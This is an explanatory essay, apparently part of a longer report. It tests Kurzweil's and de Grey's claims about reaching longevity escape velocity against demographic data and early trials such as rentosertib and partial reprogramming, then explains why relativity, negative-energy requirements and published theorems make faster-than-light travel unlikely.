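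By 2018–19, life expectancy at birth in these regions was rising by 55 days a year for men and 35 for women, compared with Kurzweil's five months, or about 150 days. Even the tenth of regions with the highest life expectancy gained only 77 days a year for men and 44 for women in the 2010s. The Harvard geneticist David Sinclair, who is also optimistic about ageing, estimates three months, according to Griffin (2026) in *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean*.

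Life expectancy at birth can also rise by a year in a single year without any adult coming near escape velocity. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) gives the example of people born in 1902, who lived on average 1.08 years longer than those born in 1901. More than a third of the gain came from fewer deaths before the age of five, which did not lengthen the lives of people who were already 60.

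De Grey proposes to repair seven kinds of damage that build up in cells and tissues, and argues that the first repairs don't have to be perfect. If they added 30% to healthy life, the first patients would gain about 20 years, in which researchers could develop better repairs. He does not expect death rates to fall smoothly. People who got the first treatments only just in time would probably live no more than 20 or 30 years longer than their parents, while those a little younger might live for centuries.

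This argument makes escape velocity more plausible because nobody has to cure everything at once. But the first treatment would have to be far better than any that exists, and researchers would then have to deliver another 20 years' worth of improvement every 20 years. Patients who reached 130 might develop problems that no doctor had seen. De Grey expects researchers to anticipate these problems, but they would have no older patients to learn from.

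De Grey's timetable was more cautious than Kurzweil's. In 2004 he thought effective treatments for people were at least 25 years away and possibly 100. He was more optimistic about mice, and thought it highly likely that researchers with about $100 million a year could triple the remaining lifespan of middle-aged mice within ten years. No laboratory had done this by 2014, though de Grey's programme never had that much money.

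### Is life expectancy approaching a limit?

The demographer Jay Olshansky told TIME (2024) that he and his colleagues predicted in 1990 that gains in life expectancy would begin to slow at the start of the twenty-first century. That forecast has been much more accurate than Kurzweil's forecasts about medicine.

*Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*, published by Olshansky and colleagues in 2024, examined the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, along with Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. It found that gains in life expectancy had slowed markedly, according to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* In these populations, an average of 5.1% of newborn girls and 1.8% of newborn boys are expected to reach 100. Hong Kong had the highest figures, at 12.8% and 4.4%.

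Olshansky and colleagues also calculated that deaths from all causes would have to fall by 9.5% to raise men's life expectancy from 82 to 83, and by 20.3% to raise women's from 88 to 89. The eight-year rule gives about 8% for either sex, so the required fall depends a good deal on the method. The two methods give similar results for large gains. Olshansky and colleagues say that a life expectancy of 110 would require the cure or elimination of most major causes of death, which is consistent with the 90% cut in the table above.

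Andrade and colleagues forecast how long people born between 1939 and 2000 will live in 23 rich countries. For people born between 1900 and 1938, the highest national life expectancy rose by 0.46 years per birth year. Had that continued, people born in 1980 in the leading country could have expected to reach 100. Six forecasting methods instead gave gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, 37–52% slower, and no generation in the study reaches an average of 100 in any of the forecasts.

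Such forecasts have sometimes been too pessimistic, so Andrade and colleagues tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans are largely known. Some methods underestimated the gains, but not by enough to explain the whole slowdown. Even when the team doubled the predicted rate of improvement at every age, a substantial slowdown remained.

In Switzerland, a frequent leader in life expectancy, 54% of the slowdown came from smaller gains among children under five and only 5% from people over 60. So few children now die in rich countries that saving the rest would barely raise average life expectancy. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence that old age resists treatment. But it undermines Amodei's appeal to the trend, because most of the twentieth-century doubling came from preventing early deaths, and that gain cannot be repeated. Amodei concedes that another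 doubling would need different methods.

De Grey accepts the data in Olshansky's paper but objects to the word "implausible" in its title. He says the paper shows only that large gains need a breakthrough against ageing, and gives no reason to think one won't come. William Mair, who studies ageing at Harvard, makes a similar point in *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024). Between 1990 and 2019, nobody was using treatments designed to slow ageing, so the records cannot show whether such treatments would work. Olshansky and colleagues write that the limits are "not brick walls for longevity".

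Bonnet and colleagues add that life expectancy in the longest-lived regions of Western Europe has kept rising at a fairly steady rate, which suggests that ordinary medicine and healthier living have not reached their limit. In the 1960s, many experts thought progress was over, just before better prevention and treatment of heart disease produced another large gain.

Olshansky has a bet with the biologist Steven Austad, who said in 2000 that the first person to live to 150 had already been born. Both men agree that Austad can win only if somebody finds a way to treat ageing itself.

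### A drug that AI discovered

AI has begun to produce drugs for diseases of old age. The best-documented is rentosertib, which the company Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico's AI tools identified the protein TNIK as a likely cause of the scarring, then designed a molecule to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from identifying TNIK to choosing the molecule, and describes a safety trial in 78 healthy people.

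According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the next trial involved 71 patients in China, who could keep taking their usual medicines. For 12 weeks, three groups of 18 took different doses and 17 people took a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety, but doctors also measured how much air each patient could breathe out after a deep breath.

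AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose (95% range 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres on placebo (95% range −116.1 to 75.6). The difference is about 119 millilitres, but a rough calculation from those ranges gives it a 95% range of −11 to 249, so chance could explain it. Seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo.

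These results justified a larger trial, which began in September 2026. Insilico Medicine (2026) plans to treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks. If all goes well, the trial's lead investigator expects final approval three to four years after the trial's start, which is at least twice as long as the AI-driven design work took.

AJMC also reported in 2025 that AI-discovered drugs had failed in mid-stage trials about as often as other drugs, and that none had passed the final stage. If AI only finds candidates faster, companies will save time and money at the start but still spend years on trials that mostly fail. Better predictions of which drugs will work in people would save far more. Rentosertib is a treatment for one disease, pulmonary fibrosis, and even a cure for it would add very little to average life expectancy.

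### Making old cells young again

Partial reprogramming comes closer to treating ageing itself. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell, which can become almost any type of cell. Organs would stop working if their cells reverted this far, so researchers now switch on three of the four genes for a short time. They hope to make an old nerve cell work like a young one while it remains a nerve cell. Sinclair theorises that cells age largely because they lose the chemical marks that control which genes they use, and that reprogramming restores these marks.

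In 2020 his laboratory used the three genes to restore vision in old mice and in mice with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Life Biosciences (2026) announced in January that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed the company, which he co-founded, to test the method in people. The first person received the treatment in June.

In the treatment that Ledford (2026) describes in *World-first*, a harmless virus carries the three genes into nerve cells at the back of the eye. The genes switch on only while the patient takes an antibiotic, so the patient can stop taking it if something goes wrong. The main fear is that reprogramming could turn some cells cancerous. The eye is a fairly safe place to start because a failure there is less likely to kill the patient. The company plans to treat up to 12 people with glaucoma, and later some with another disease of the optic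 nerve.

In October Life Biosciences reported on the first three patients. None had a serious adverse event in 56 days, and two did better on a visual field test. An independent safety board then recommended a dose three times as large. The improvement is weak evidence that the treatment works, because the trial has no comparison group and patients often do better on such tests with practice. Life Biosciences' chief scientific officer, Sharon Rosenzweig-Lipson, told Ledford that the company was not yet attempting "whole-body rejuvenation".

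Sinclair's laboratory is also working on a pill called SL-100, which might reach cells throughout the body. In October the laboratory reported that mice bred to age unusually fast lived 25% longer on average when given the pill. Griffin, a doctor who follows the field, notes that the study was small and unfinished, and that the 15.4% gain in median lifespan was not statistically significant. Another Harvard group tried to rejuvenate whole mice with a different mixture of chemicals, which either did nothing or poisoned them, depending on the dose.

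Biologists discovered reprogramming without AI, but AI may improve it. In 2025 OpenAI and the company Retro Biosciences reported that an AI model had redesigned two of Yamanaka's proteins, and that the new versions increased signs of reprogramming in laboratory cells more than fiftyfold. The improvement was in an early step, and nobody yet knows whether stronger reprogramming is safe in a living person.

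### Why would proof take years?

A trial can show within months that a drug improves breathing, but proving that a drug slows ageing takes much longer because the benefit builds up gradually. Suppose a drug makes 65-year-olds age 20% more slowly. After five years they have aged only four years, and their risk of dying is about 8% lower than it would be without the drug. The table shows roughly how many volunteers a trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in deaths.

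| Length of the trial | Volunteers needed |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 million |
| 5 years | 180,000 |
| 10 years | 17,000 |

A far more powerful treatment would be much quicker to test. If it cut 65-year-olds' risk of death to that of 45-year-olds, a drop of more than 80%, a two-year trial of about 600 people could probably detect the change. But the trial couldn't show how long the benefit would last, or whether the treatment would cause cancer ten years later.

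Regulation is another difficulty because the FDA does not recognise ageing as a disease. Companies therefore choose a particular illness, as Life Biosciences did with glaucoma, and test whether that illness improves.

Researchers hope to shorten trials by using biomarkers, measurements of how fast a person is ageing. "Ageing clocks", for example, estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA or from proteins in the blood. Insilico Medicine says rentosertib lowered biological age on six such clocks. If a clock reliably predicted later illness and death, a trial could take months instead of a decade. Amodei suggests that reliable biomarkers may be the most important thing the field lacks.

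A drug may change the measurement without helping the patient. In 2006 Pfizer stopped a large trial of torcetrapib, a drug that greatly raised "good" cholesterol, because more people were dying on it than without it. An ageing clock trained on data from untreated people could mislead doctors in the same way. To check for this, researchers have to compare the clock's readings with what later happens to treated patients, which takes years the first time. They could save some of that time by testing clocks on stored blood from old trials with known outcomes, though no past trial is known to have slowed ageing.

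The lack of long-term data also limits Kurzweil's simulated humans. Scientists could check a simulation's predictions about untreated ageing against the millions of people who have grown old without treatment, but they couldn't check its predictions about 30 years on a rejuvenation drug, because nobody has taken one for that long.

These delays make 2032 very unlikely. A treatment available to patients by then would probably have to enter its final trial by 2028 or 2029, but by October 2026 the first human test of partial reprogramming had published results for only three patients. No one could confirm in 2032 that escape velocity had arrived, because it depends on whether later treatments keep coming.

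### How long would people live without ageing?

If ageing stopped at 35 and the yearly risk of dying stayed at 1 in 1,000, people would live for another 1,000 years on average. Half would die within 693 years, and about one in a hundred would live for more than another 4,600. These lifespans would be much shorter if ageing stopped later in life.

| Age at which the risk stops rising | Yearly risk | Average years left | Chance of living another 100 years |
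|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% |
| 51 | 0.4% | 250 | 67% |
| 67 | 1.6% | 62 | 20% |
| 83 | 6.4% | 16 | 0.1% |

An 83-year-old would therefore need a treatment that reversed ageing, since merely stopping it would leave an average of 16 years.

Any fixed yearly risk of death, however small, makes death certain eventually. People could have a chance of living for ever only if their yearly risk kept falling fast enough. In theory, de Grey's figures meet that condition. If ageing raises the risk by 10% a year and medicine cuts it by 10%, the risk falls by 1% a year (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). For somebody who starts at 1 in 1,000, the risks of all future years add up to 0.001 ÷ 0.01, or 0.1, which means about a 90% chance of never dying.

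That absurd result comes from applying the 10% cut to every cause of death forever. Medicine might keep reducing deaths from disease, but it can't make car crashes, wars or the death of the Sun 10% less dangerous every year.

### Nanorobots and digital copies

Kurzweil's later stages are meant to remove dangers that ordinary medicine can't. His nanorobots would travel through the blood, repair cells, destroy tumours and eventually connect the brain to computers outside the body. The closest existing devices are far simpler. In 2018 researchers injected mice with tiny tubes of folded DNA that opened when they met a tumour's blood vessels and released a protein that clotted the blood and cut off the tumour's supply. Each tube could do only one task, and only once. A repair robot would also need power, a way to find its target, instructions for many different repairs and protection from the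 immune system, and factories would have to make billions of them. Living cells already do much of this, so the idea breaks no physical law, but no working prototype supports a date in the 2030s.

A digital copy would require a scan of the brain detailed enough for a computer to reproduce its behaviour. In 2024 scientists published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. To make the fly's diagram, researchers had to cut a dead brain into thousands of thin slices. The diagram shows which cells connect but leaves out much of the chemistry that controls how they behave. AI traced most of the connections and could make larger maps practical, but copying a mind would also require recording whatever else it depends on, and nobody knows exactly what that is.

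Backups could greatly reduce the risk of accidental death. If each of three copies had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being destroyed each year, and people replaced any that were lost, all three would be lost in the same year about once in a billion years on average. This estimate assumes that the risks to each copy are independent, but a war, a software fault or an owner who stopped paying for the computers could destroy all three at once.

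Whether the copy would be the same person is a philosophical question that better scanners can't settle. Some philosophers think that a person survives wherever the same memories, character and plans continue, which would include a good enough copy. Others think that a person is a particular living body or brain, so the copy would be somebody new who remembers the original's life.

A scan that leaves the original unharmed is the hardest case for the first view. Two people then wake up with the same memories, and if one dies the next day, the other's survival seems little comfort to the dying one. Kurzweil recognises this problem and prefers gradual replacement, in which machines take over a few neurons at a time while the person stays awake. Since no single step seems to end one life and begin another, he concludes that the same person survives the whole process. But small steps can add up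 to a large change, just as a person who loses one hair at a time ends up bald even though no single hair makes the difference.

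## Could AI make faster-than-light travel possible?

AI could help people travel faster than light only if the laws of nature allow it, and the evidence suggests that they don't. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, permits hypothetical spacetimes in which a ship reaches its destination before a ray of light would. But the best-studied designs need negative energy in amounts that nobody knows how to produce, and they would probably let people send messages into their own past. A superintelligence might still find that physicists have the laws wrong.

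### Kurzweil's conjecture

In a 2002 talk, transcribed in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil said that intelligence could fill the universe within 300 years if the speed of light is not a limit. He stressed that this was a conjecture. If light speed is a limit and nature offers no shortcuts, he expected intelligence to use nearly all the matter and energy in and around the solar system within about 200 years, and then to spread slowly.

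Kurzweil based the figure of 300 years on the growth of computing capacity, which he assumed would keep multiplying by at least 1,000 every decade. Thirty decades of such growth give a factor of 10⁹⁰, and the physicist Seth Lloyd had estimated that the universe's particles represent about 10⁹⁰ bits of information. The calculation suggests when computers would need all the matter in the universe, but not how they could reach it. The edge of the observable universe is now about 46 billion light years away, so getting there in 300 years would take an average speed of about 150 million times that of light.

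Three years later, in *What do you believe is true even though you cannot prove it?*, Kurzweil (2005) made the bolder prediction that people will find ways around the speed of light as a limit on communication. Among other reasons, he cited measurements at a natural nuclear reactor that ran in West Africa two billion years ago. They had suggested that a constant of physics linked to the speed of light had since changed by 4.5 parts in 100 million, and he thought engineers might learn to magnify such a change. By his reasoning, light would have sped up by about 13 metres per second over that time. Later studies of the reactor found no clear change, and a higher speed of light would still limit communication.

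He also suggested using wormholes, which are tunnels between distant places. He argued that a tunnel a few thousandths of a millimetre wide would be enough, because people would only need to send microscopic robots and information.

Both ideas rely on the general argument that an advanced civilisation will find and exploit any way around the limit, however subtle. That may be true, but it gives no reason to think that a way exists, just as a similar argument would give no reason to think that perpetual motion is possible.

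### Why can't a ship just keep accelerating?

In special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, the energy needed to bring a mass m to a speed v is:

energy = mc² × (1 ÷ √(1 − v²/c²) − 1)

Here c is the speed of light. As v approaches c, the square root approaches zero and the energy grows without limit. The table gives this energy for a 1,000-tonne ship with a perfectly efficient engine, in years of humanity's present energy use.

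| Speed, compared with light | Energy needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 22 years |
| 90% | 180 years |
| 99% | 870 years |
| 99.9% | 3,000 years |
| 99.99% | 9,900 years |
| 100% | Infinite |

Physicists routinely see this pattern in particle accelerators. The protons in the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva reach 99.999999% of the speed of light, and giving them more energy hardly makes them faster. The formula contains only the ship's mass and speed, so a better engine would not change the result.

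This argument rules out accelerating past the speed of light, but not a signal that always moves faster than light or a shorter route to the destination. Those possibilities raise a different problem.

### Why would a faster signal threaten cause and effect?

Observers who move relative to one another disagree about how much time passes between two distant events. If people on Earth measure a time t and a distance x between the events, an observer moving in the same direction at speed v measures a time t′:

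t′ = (t − vx/c²) ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

Suppose a signal covers 4 light years in 1 year, and an observer moves in the same direction at half the speed of light. Then vx/c² is 2 years, so the top of the fraction is 1 − 2 = −1. The bottom is 0.866, so t′ is about −1.15 years, which means that for this observer the signal arrives before it leaves.

The observer's clocks are working properly, and relativity gives no reason to prefer Earth's account. The problem never arises for signals at or below the speed of light, because vx/c² is then always smaller than t. For these signals, all observers agree which event came first, so they can agree which caused the other.

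A reversed order might be harmless if nobody could use it, but a reply makes it usable. Suppose Earth sends the signal on 1 January to a point 4 light years away. As it arrives, a ship passes that point, moving away from Earth at half the speed of light. The crew reply at once with the same type of transmitter, whose signals travel at four times the speed of light relative to the ship. By the same formula, the reply reaches Earth 52 days before Earth sent the signal. If people on Earth had agreed to send the signal only if no reply had come, this would be a contradiction, because the reply would prevent the signal that caused it.

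Relativity could be wrong in a way that prevents a faster-than-light reply from arriving before the original message was sent. This would be the case if all faster-than-light signals had to move forwards in time according to one special set of observers. But relativity treats all steadily moving observers alike, and more than a century of experiments has found no sign of a special set.

Quantum entanglement links the results of measurements on distant particles, but it does not provide a faster-than-light signal either. Kurzweil acknowledged this in 2002, saying that entanglement transmits only randomness.

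### Alcubierre's warp bubble

General relativity allows more possibilities because space itself can stretch and shrink. In *The warp drive*, Alcubierre (1994) proposed a bubble in which space contracts ahead of a ship and expands behind it. He compared this to the very early universe, when expansion may have moved objects apart faster than light, although no object outran the light beside it. Light inside the bubble would move along with the ship, so the ship would not outrun it either.

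The bubble has a simple mathematical description. With time and distance measured so that c is 1, the interval ds between nearby events is:

ds² = −dt² + (dx − v f dt)² + dy² + dz²

Here v is the bubble's speed and f describes its shape, falling from 1 around the ship to 0 far away. A ship at the centre moves a distance dx = v dt, so the bracket is zero and ds² is −dt². The ship's clock therefore runs at the same rate as clocks on Earth, and the crew feel no acceleration, whatever the value of v. If the bubble sped up for half the journey and slowed down for the rest, it could cover 4 light years in a year.

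Einstein's equations then give the energy that space must contain to have this shape. In suitable units, the energy density is:

−(v² ρ² ÷ 32π r²) × (df/dr)²

Here r is the distance from the ship and ρ is the distance from its line of travel. Everything after the minus sign is a square or a ratio of squares, so the energy density is never positive. It is most negative in a ring around the ship, where the bubble's wall is steepest. It is negative even if the bubble moves at walking pace, so the negative energy comes from the bubble's shape as well as its speed.

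Physicists use assumptions called energy conditions, under which, roughly, no observer measures negative energy density. Ordinary matter satisfies them, but they are not proven laws, and Alcubierre pointed out that quantum physics allows exceptions. In the Casimir effect, the space between two metal plates has slightly less energy than empty space. Ideal plates a ten-thousandth of a millimetre apart would produce about −4 joules per cubic metre, but the plates' mass would contain vastly more positive energy.

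*The Warp Drive*, a doctoral thesis by Dos Santos Pereira (2025), argues that negative energy may not always be necessary. It combines Alcubierre's geometry with several ordinary kinds of matter. With dust, the equations left only empty space. A simple fluid could have positive density only if the bubble's shape involved the square root of −1. A fluid with different pressures in different directions looked more promising. However, the bubble's geometry determines the energy density, so changing the matter can't make it positive for a real bubble of this type.

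### How much negative energy would a bubble need?

Quantum theory also seems to limit how much negative energy can exist and for how long. In the simplest case, halving the time allows sixteen times the density. Pfenning and Ford applied such a limit to Alcubierre's bubble in *The unphysical nature of "Warp Drive"* and found that its wall could be no thicker than about 100 Planck lengths times the bubble's speed in multiples of light speed. The Planck length is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, so the wall of a bubble moving at light speed would be about a billion billion times thinner than a proton.

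A thinner wall takes more energy because it is steeper. Pfenning and Ford calculated that a bubble with a radius of 100 metres would need negative energy equivalent to roughly ten billion times the mass of the visible universe. A faster bubble could have a thicker wall, but the total would still rise in proportion to its speed. If the quantum limit did not apply and the wall could be one metre thick, the total would fall to about a quarter of the Sun's mass, or some 80,000 Earths.

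Other warp bubble designs need less energy. Dos Santos Pereira recounts that Van den Broeck changed the bubble's geometry and cut the total to the energy equivalent of a few times the Sun's mass. Van den Broeck's bubble has a roomy interior inside a microscopic outer surface.

Pfenning and Ford's result depends on the assumption of a simple kind of quantum field. They also took a limit derived for flat spacetime and applied it over times so short that the bubble's spacetime looks nearly flat. *The quantum inequalities do not forbid spacetime shortcuts* argues that such limits do not rule out these journeys. But it also argues that the need for negative energy is unsurprising, because a shortcut made only of positive energy should have a positive total mass, and these shortcuts by definition do not. The exact amount of negative energy required is therefore open to dispute, but the need for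 some is much better supported.

### Could a crew steer the bubble?

Passengers in a faster-than-light bubble would also be unable to control it, because no signal from the ship could reach the front of the bubble. Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron (2026) illustrate this in *General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes* with a light that the captain shines forwards. The light pulls ahead of the ship at first, but as it nears the front wall it slows relative to the bubble until the two move at the same speed, so it never reaches the front.

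Someone outside the bubble would therefore have to prepare its whole route in advance, travelling no faster than light. If the destination were 100 light years away, this would take at least a century.

A related design, the Krasnikov tube, keeps this delay on the outward trip. A ship travels out slower than light and leaves behind it a corridor of altered spacetime, through which it can return. The round trip can then be arbitrarily short by Earth's clocks. The tube also needs negative energy.

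A bubble would also have to survive the journey. Barzegar and colleagues cite a calculation that quantum radiation would build up at the edge of a faster-than-light bubble and probably destroy the bubble. Clough, Dietrich and Khan simulated slower bubbles and found them unstable too. Tangermann reported in *Alien Warp Drives May Have Left Trails Through Space, Scientists Say* (2024) that they knew of no form of matter that would keep one stable. Space Daily's *In 2026, physicists allowed an Alcubierre-shaped warp field to evolve* (2026) describes another failure of this kind. The model assumed that the field's parts move freely, but neighbouring paths crossed, so it gave several velocities for the same place.

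### Wormholes

A wormhole would connect two distant places through a short throat. A traveller could move slower than light the whole way and still arrive before a light ray that took the long route.

The throat needs negative energy to spread light rays apart. Rays converge as they enter one end and must diverge as they leave the other, but ordinary matter bends rays towards one another. *Constraints on Reversing the Thermodynamic Arrow of Time from Black Hole Thermodynamics* (2025) gives the calculation for a round wormhole that doesn't change with time. At a throat of radius r₀, the energy along a light ray's path is proportional to (b′ − 1) ÷ r₀², where b′ is a number describing the throat's shape. The tunnel opens out only if b′ is less than 1, which makes the energy negative.

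Wormholes that people could cross would need more than the brief negative energy that quantum fields often produce. *Exotic solutions in General Relativity* (2007) describes a weaker energy condition, which requires only that the total energy along a light ray's entire path is not negative. Such wormholes violate even this condition. *Obstructions to Traversable Wormholes in Einstein-Dirac Theory* (2026) calls it a major open question whether any of them are physically realistic.

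*Quantum Field Theory Constrains Traversable Wormhole Geometries* argues that the quantum limits on negative energy also apply to wormholes. According to Pfenning and Ford's summary of the result, a steady wormhole must either be only a few Planck lengths in size or confine its negative energy to an extremely thin band. Kurzweil quotes an estimate that a wormhole one nanometre wide could carry 10⁶⁹ bits a second. Such a wormhole would be about 6 × 10²⁵ Planck lengths wide.

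In 2018 Juan Maldacena and two colleagues described a wormhole that known kinds of quantum effect might hold open, but going through it would take longer than going around it. Kurzweil hoped that the Big Bang had left behind a network of natural wormholes that people could use, but astronomers have not found any. People who built their own wormhole would have to carry one end to the destination at less than the speed of light.

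### Has anyone removed the need for negative energy?

In 2020 the physicist Erik Lentz announced a design for a faster-than-light bubble with only positive energy, which an ordinary plasma might produce. The claim drew wide press coverage, but it contradicted a theorem that Santiago, Schuster and Visser published soon afterwards. Celmaster and Rubin (2025), in *Violations of the Weak Energy Condition for Lentz Warp Drives*, recalculated the energy directly from Lentz's geometry and found that some regions had negative energy, which resolved the conflict.

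Lentz had built the bubble from a function that was supposed to solve a particular equation. Celmaster and Rubin showed that it did not, and that this had led to a sign error in the energy. They then corrected the function almost everywhere, and also tried rectangular sources in place of Lentz's diamond-shaped ones. Both new versions still had negative energy. Lentz had not published a formula for his source, so they reconstructed it from his description and a diagram. Varying its details made no important difference.

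Lentz's result would have been incomplete even without the error, because it covered only one set of observers, and an energy density that is positive for one observer can be negative for another. For example, if a material has an energy density of 1 unit and a tension of 3 units, an observer moving along the direction of the tension at 70% of light speed measures an energy density of (1 − 0.49 × 3) ÷ (1 − 0.49), or −0.92 units.

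Le (2026), in *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes*, therefore checked four published designs in every direction a light ray could take, with strict bounds on the numerical error. All four had negative energy, in this sense, in the bubble's wall. In one design, whose energy is mostly positive in its own rest frame, checking only the usual set of observers would have missed about 73% of the places in the sampled wall where some observer measures negative energy.

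Hanks (2026) writes in *Could warp drives ever be possible?* that a growing number of physicists are wondering about that question. Some of this interest is in designs that stay below the speed of light. In 2021 Alexey Bobrick and Gianni Martire described any warp drive as a shell of ordinary or exotic material that coasts at a steady speed. In 2024 a group including both of them proposed a slower-than-light shell with only positive energy, though it would still have to be pushed up to speed.

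Barzegar and colleagues say that even this slower design fails. The 2024 proposal starts from a shell with constant density and positive pressure, but when they fitted such a shell to flat space inside and normal gravity outside, the pressure at its inner surface was negative. Le notes that testing the energy conditions cannot settle this dispute. Whichever side is right, the shell does not support faster-than-light travel.

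### What do the theorems rule out?

Barzegar and colleagues also sorted the existing designs by their assumptions, listed 37 errors in the literature and proved several new results. Most published designs are what the table calls standard bubbles. In these, space is flat at any one moment, clocks that drift with the bubble's material all keep the same time, and the distortion fades with distance. The table also includes an older theorem by Robert Low, which covers any kind of warp drive.

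| Result | What it assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Low, 1999 | Matter has positive energy, and its energy never flows faster than light | Nobody can choose to make a journey and arrive sooner than light would |
| Santiago and colleagues, 2022 | A standard bubble | Some light rays meet negative energy |
| Barzegar and colleagues, 2026 | A standard bubble, and a universe whose state at one moment fixes its past and future | Nobody can build a bubble that goes faster than light |

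Low's theorem is the most informative because it doesn't depend on the shape of the bubble. Avoiding its conclusion would require matter that breaks its assumptions, not just a cleverer arrangement of ordinary matter. The 2026 theorem assumes nothing about energy, but it does assume that the universe is fully predictable from its state at one moment. Barzegar and colleagues suggest that this might not hold in a universe where people could reshape spacetime at will.

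They also list assumptions that a designer could drop. The material could move across the bubble, space could be curved, or the universe could be closed, so that no region is infinitely far from the bubble. The proof that light rays must meet negative energy no longer works if the distortion doesn't have to fade away. But they warn against using any of this to speculate about technology.

Even a warp drive that no theorem ruled out would raise the problem of replies arriving before their messages are sent. Alcubierre suspected that people could use bubbles like his to travel into the past. Shoshany and Snodgrass (2023), in *Warp Drives and Closed Timelike Curves*, constructed an exact spacetime in which this happens. Passengers leave a standard bubble at the velocity they had before the trip, so two standard bubbles can't return them to the time and place they left unless they also use rockets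 to change velocity. Shoshany and Snodgrass let clocks run at different rates in different parts of the bubble, which allows passengers to step out at rest relative to a moving space station. They also gave each bubble a definite edge so that the outward and return bubbles don't interfere.

In their illustration, each bubble travels at about four times the speed of light, the station moves at about 66% of the speed of light, and the traveller gets home before setting out. Their spacetime still needs negative energy, so it is not evidence that time travel is possible, but it means that anyone who expects a practical warp drive has to explain what would stop people from using two as a time machine. Stephen Hawking conjectured that the laws of physics always prevent travel into the past, but nobody has proved it.

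### What could a superintelligence change?

Of the three kinds of obstacle described earlier, the light-speed limit looks most like a physical law. A superintelligence could look in two places for signs that people have misunderstood this limit.

An AI could look for gaps in the theorems. This is mathematical work, which AI became extremely good at in 2026. Without any new experiment, an AI might find a spacetime that avoids every known objection, or it might equally well prove a stronger theorem that closes the remaining gaps.

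AI could also look for a deeper theory. Physicists know that general relativity is incomplete because they have not fully combined it with quantum theory. But a new theory would have to agree with all existing measurements. In 2017, for example, gravitational waves and light from two colliding neutron stars reached Earth within two seconds of each other after travelling for 130 million years. A deeper theory can also add limits, as Einstein's did by introducing a maximum speed that Newton's physics did not have.

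Checking the AI's theory would require a far more powerful instrument than any that exists, unless the AI found an indirect test. The combined effects of gravity and quantum theory should become strong at energies about a million billion times higher than the Large Hadron Collider can reach.

Kurzweil compared achieving faster-than-light travel with inventing the aeroplane, in which engineers built an industry on a subtle property of moving air. But aeroplanes don't break any law of physics, and people could already see from birds that heavy things can fly, whereas nobody has seen anything travel faster than light. In 2011 physicists in Italy measured subatomic particles arriving 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, then traced most of the effect to a badly connected cable.

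### Expanding at the speed of light

Intelligence could still spread beyond the solar system under a universal speed limit, but expansion would be very slow by human standards. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years wide. The table shows how long a ship would take to cross it at a constant speed. Time passes more slowly on a fast ship, so the crew would age less than people on Earth.

| Speed, compared with light | Time on Earth | Time on the ship |
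|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 million years | 995,000 years |
| 50% | 200,000 years | 173,000 years |
| 99% | 101,000 years | 14,200 years |
| 99.99% | 100,010 years | 1,410 years |

A ship that kept accelerating could make the trip even shorter by its own clock. If it sped up at the rate of Earth's gravity for half the distance and slowed down at the same rate for the rest, the crew would age only about 22 years while 100,000 years passed on Earth. At top speed, each kilogram of the ship would carry more than 50,000 times the energy contained in its mass. An AI would have less need for such speeds, because it could switch itself off for the journey.

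Machines that stop to build copies of themselves would take longer. If they travelled 10 light years at a tenth of light speed and then spent a century building the next ships, they would advance 10 light years every 200 years and cross the galaxy in two million years. That is very short compared with the galaxy's age of about 13 billion years.

The light-speed limit also ends exponential growth. Kurzweil's thousandfold increase every decade means that computing capacity doubles every year, but the volume that ships can reach at the speed of light grows only with the cube of the time. After 300 years that volume is growing by 1% a year, and after 3,000 years by 0.1%. A civilisation that had expanded at light speed for 300 years would have reached only a few hundred thousand of the galaxy's 100 billion or more stars.

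An AI spread across the galaxy could not act as a single mind. At the speed of light, a question sent from one side to the other would take 200,000 years to get an answer. Most of the universe would be out of reach forever, because distant galaxies are receding too quickly. Even travellers who left today at the speed of light could reach only about 5% of the volume of the observable universe.

Kurzweil saw no sign that any other civilisation had spread its intelligence through the universe, and concluded that humanity is probably the first to come this far. The lack of such signs is also weak evidence against faster-than-light travel. If such travel were possible, a civilisation anywhere in the universe could have reached Earth by now, rather than only those that arose close enough and long enough ago.
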